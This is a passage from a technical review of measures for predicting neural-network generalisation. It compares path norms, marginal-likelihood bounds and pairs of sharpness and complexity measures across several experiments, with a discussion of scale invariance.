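The path norm is less stable than the ordinary norm of the weights, although only the path norm is invariant to rescaling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to measures that multiply many layers together, because taking the 50th root of a measure would reduce a factor of $10^{28}$ to less than 4 without changing how the measure ranks networks. A stable measure is also not necessarily a good one. Zhang and Louis note that the number of parameters scores perfectly on stability but is widely regarded as a poor measure of complexity for deep networks.

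### A bound that tracks the data

The marginal-likelihood bound, which depends on the probability that random weights fit the training set, tracked the data much better. Zhang and Louis computed it for two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. It ranked the three datasets in the correct order of difficulty, stayed close to the test errors, and reproduced how quickly the error on each dataset fell with more data. It also rose smoothly as the researchers randomised more labels. A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the squared norm of the weights took nearly the same values on all three datasets.

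Another experiment scrambled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same permutation to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, but it makes the task harder for a convolutional network. Permuting each image independently at random destroys the information that both networks need.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
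|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | about 3% | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | same permutation | about 3% | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | independent permutations | 49–50% | 0.532 |
| ResNet-50 | original | 1.4–2.5% | 0.101 |
| ResNet-50 | same permutation | 4.1–6.0% | 0.170 |
| ResNet-50 | independent permutations | 44–46% | 0.504 |

With each change, the bound moved in the same direction as the test error. For the ResNet, the path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule.

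One reply to these experiments is that a measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser, learning rate and batch size influence which function training finds. A measure that ignores them may discard the differences that practitioners want to predict. Zhang and Louis accept this argument for changes that affect the network's predictions. They recommend comparing networks at matched points in training, such as when each first classifies all the training data correctly.

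The reply is a strong objection to their preferred bound, which does not depend on the training procedure or, in its Gaussian process approximation, on the width. The bound would therefore get zero for most of the seven settings in the controlled score of Jiang and colleagues. Even if it predicted the effect of depth perfectly, its average would be about $1/7\approx0.14$, less than half the score of the path norm.

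A related objection is that the approximation omits feature learning, so its success may reveal more about Gaussian processes than about trained networks. It also omits common practices such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Zhang and Louis reply that they use the bound as a reference point, and suggest repeating the tests on tasks where feature learning matters. If the bound stopped tracking the test error on those tasks but an invariant measure of the trained weights still tracked it, this would be good evidence for the invariant measure.

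### Pairs of measures

A single number may not be enough to predict generalisation well. PAC-Bayes bounds contain both a sharpness term and a complexity term, and in June 2026 Cheng and colleagues tested whether the two predict generalisation better when kept separate. They formed 16 pairs from four sharpness measures and four complexity measures.

All four sharpness measures perturb each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling does not affect them. Two measure the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, and the other two measure how much the loss rises when the weights change substantially, typically by half their size. The complexity measures are the Euclidean norm of the weights, the path norm with $p=2$, the product of spectral norms and a "function norm". The function norm is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's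 average score across classes. It is the same for all equivalent parameters.

Cheng and colleagues count 12 of the 16 pairs as scale-invariant, all except those that use the Euclidean norm. This is correct for layer-wise rescaling. But neuron-wise rescaling also changes the product of spectral norms, so only the eight pairs that use the path norm or the function norm are invariant to it.

To score a pair of sharpness and complexity measures, they take all cases in which one network is lower than another on both, and calculate the percentage in which it still has the larger generalisation gap. Guessing would give about 50%. The table shows the results for one of the large-perturbation sharpness measures, the average rise in loss under random noise.

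| Networks | Function norm | Euclidean norm | Path norm | Spectral product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 14.0% |
| VGG-13 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalisation | 31.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 38.5% |
| Four architectures pooled | 2.1% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 28.2% |
| Four architectures and two optimisers pooled | 6.6% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

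The Wide ResNets classify CIFAR-100 images, and the other networks classify CIFAR-10 images. Except in the last row, all the networks were trained with SGD. Each of the first four rows compares 30 to 58 networks that share an architecture but differ in learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

Within a single architecture, the Euclidean norm predicts generalisation better than the path norm in all four cases, although it is the only complexity measure in the table that changes even under layer-wise rescaling. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the weights balanced enough that this does not matter. When they pool different architectures, both norms do much worse. Only the function norm remains reliable, though it fails for the Wide ResNet without batch normalisation.

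The size of the perturbation mattered more than either kind of invariance. For the ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, combining the Euclidean norm with local curvature gave an error rate of 49.5%. Using the large-perturbation version of sharpness instead reduced this to 3.4%, although both versions are equally invariant.

These low rates leave out every case in which sharpness and complexity disagree, and those are the difficult ones. If two measures each ordered 20% of pairs wrongly, with independent errors, only about 6% of the pairs they agreed on would be in the wrong order. For the ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, sharpness alone was wrong for 19.1% of pairs and the function norm alone for 16.2%. Independent errors would then give a rate of about 4.4%, so the observed 1.5% suggests that the two measures complement each other, but by less than the raw figures imply.

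Some of the function norm's success may also come from detecting overconfident networks. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in the loss, not in the number of errors. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles the function norm and, under cross-entropy, roughly doubles the loss on examples that the network gets confidently wrong, but leaves the number of errors unchanged. Repeating the comparison with classification errors would show how much of the norm's advantage comes from this effect.

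### How much invariance helps

A measure can rank networks from one training procedure well without being invariant. On the ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, the Euclidean norm alone put 14.0% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25.7% for the function norm alone, though the path norm did best with 8.3%. Invariance is necessary only if the collection may include rescaled copies of the same network.

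The path norm and the Euclidean norm differ in many respects besides invariance, so comparing them is a poor way to find out how much invariance contributes. The two versions of sharpness in the study by Jiang and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. Making the perturbation proportional to each weight raised $\tau$ from 0.400 to 0.484 and the controlled score from 0.398 to 0.516. The same change to a PAC-Bayes measure, which averages over random perturbations, raised $\tau$ from 0.293 to 0.365 but lowered the controlled score from 0.360 to 0.315. The proportional versions also leave out the norm of the weights, but Jiang and colleagues report that this made no significant difference. In the experiments of Zhang and Louis, proportional noise reduced the typical variation at similar test error from a factor of 1.52 to 1.27.

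These gains are modest and not entirely consistent, which suggests that imbalance is only a small part of why the measures are unreliable for networks straight from training. A direct test would compute the sum of squared weights for one collection of trained networks before and after balancing every unit, and compare how well the two values rank the networks by generalisation gap. Balancing does not change the functions or the gaps, so any improvement would have to come from removing the imbalance.
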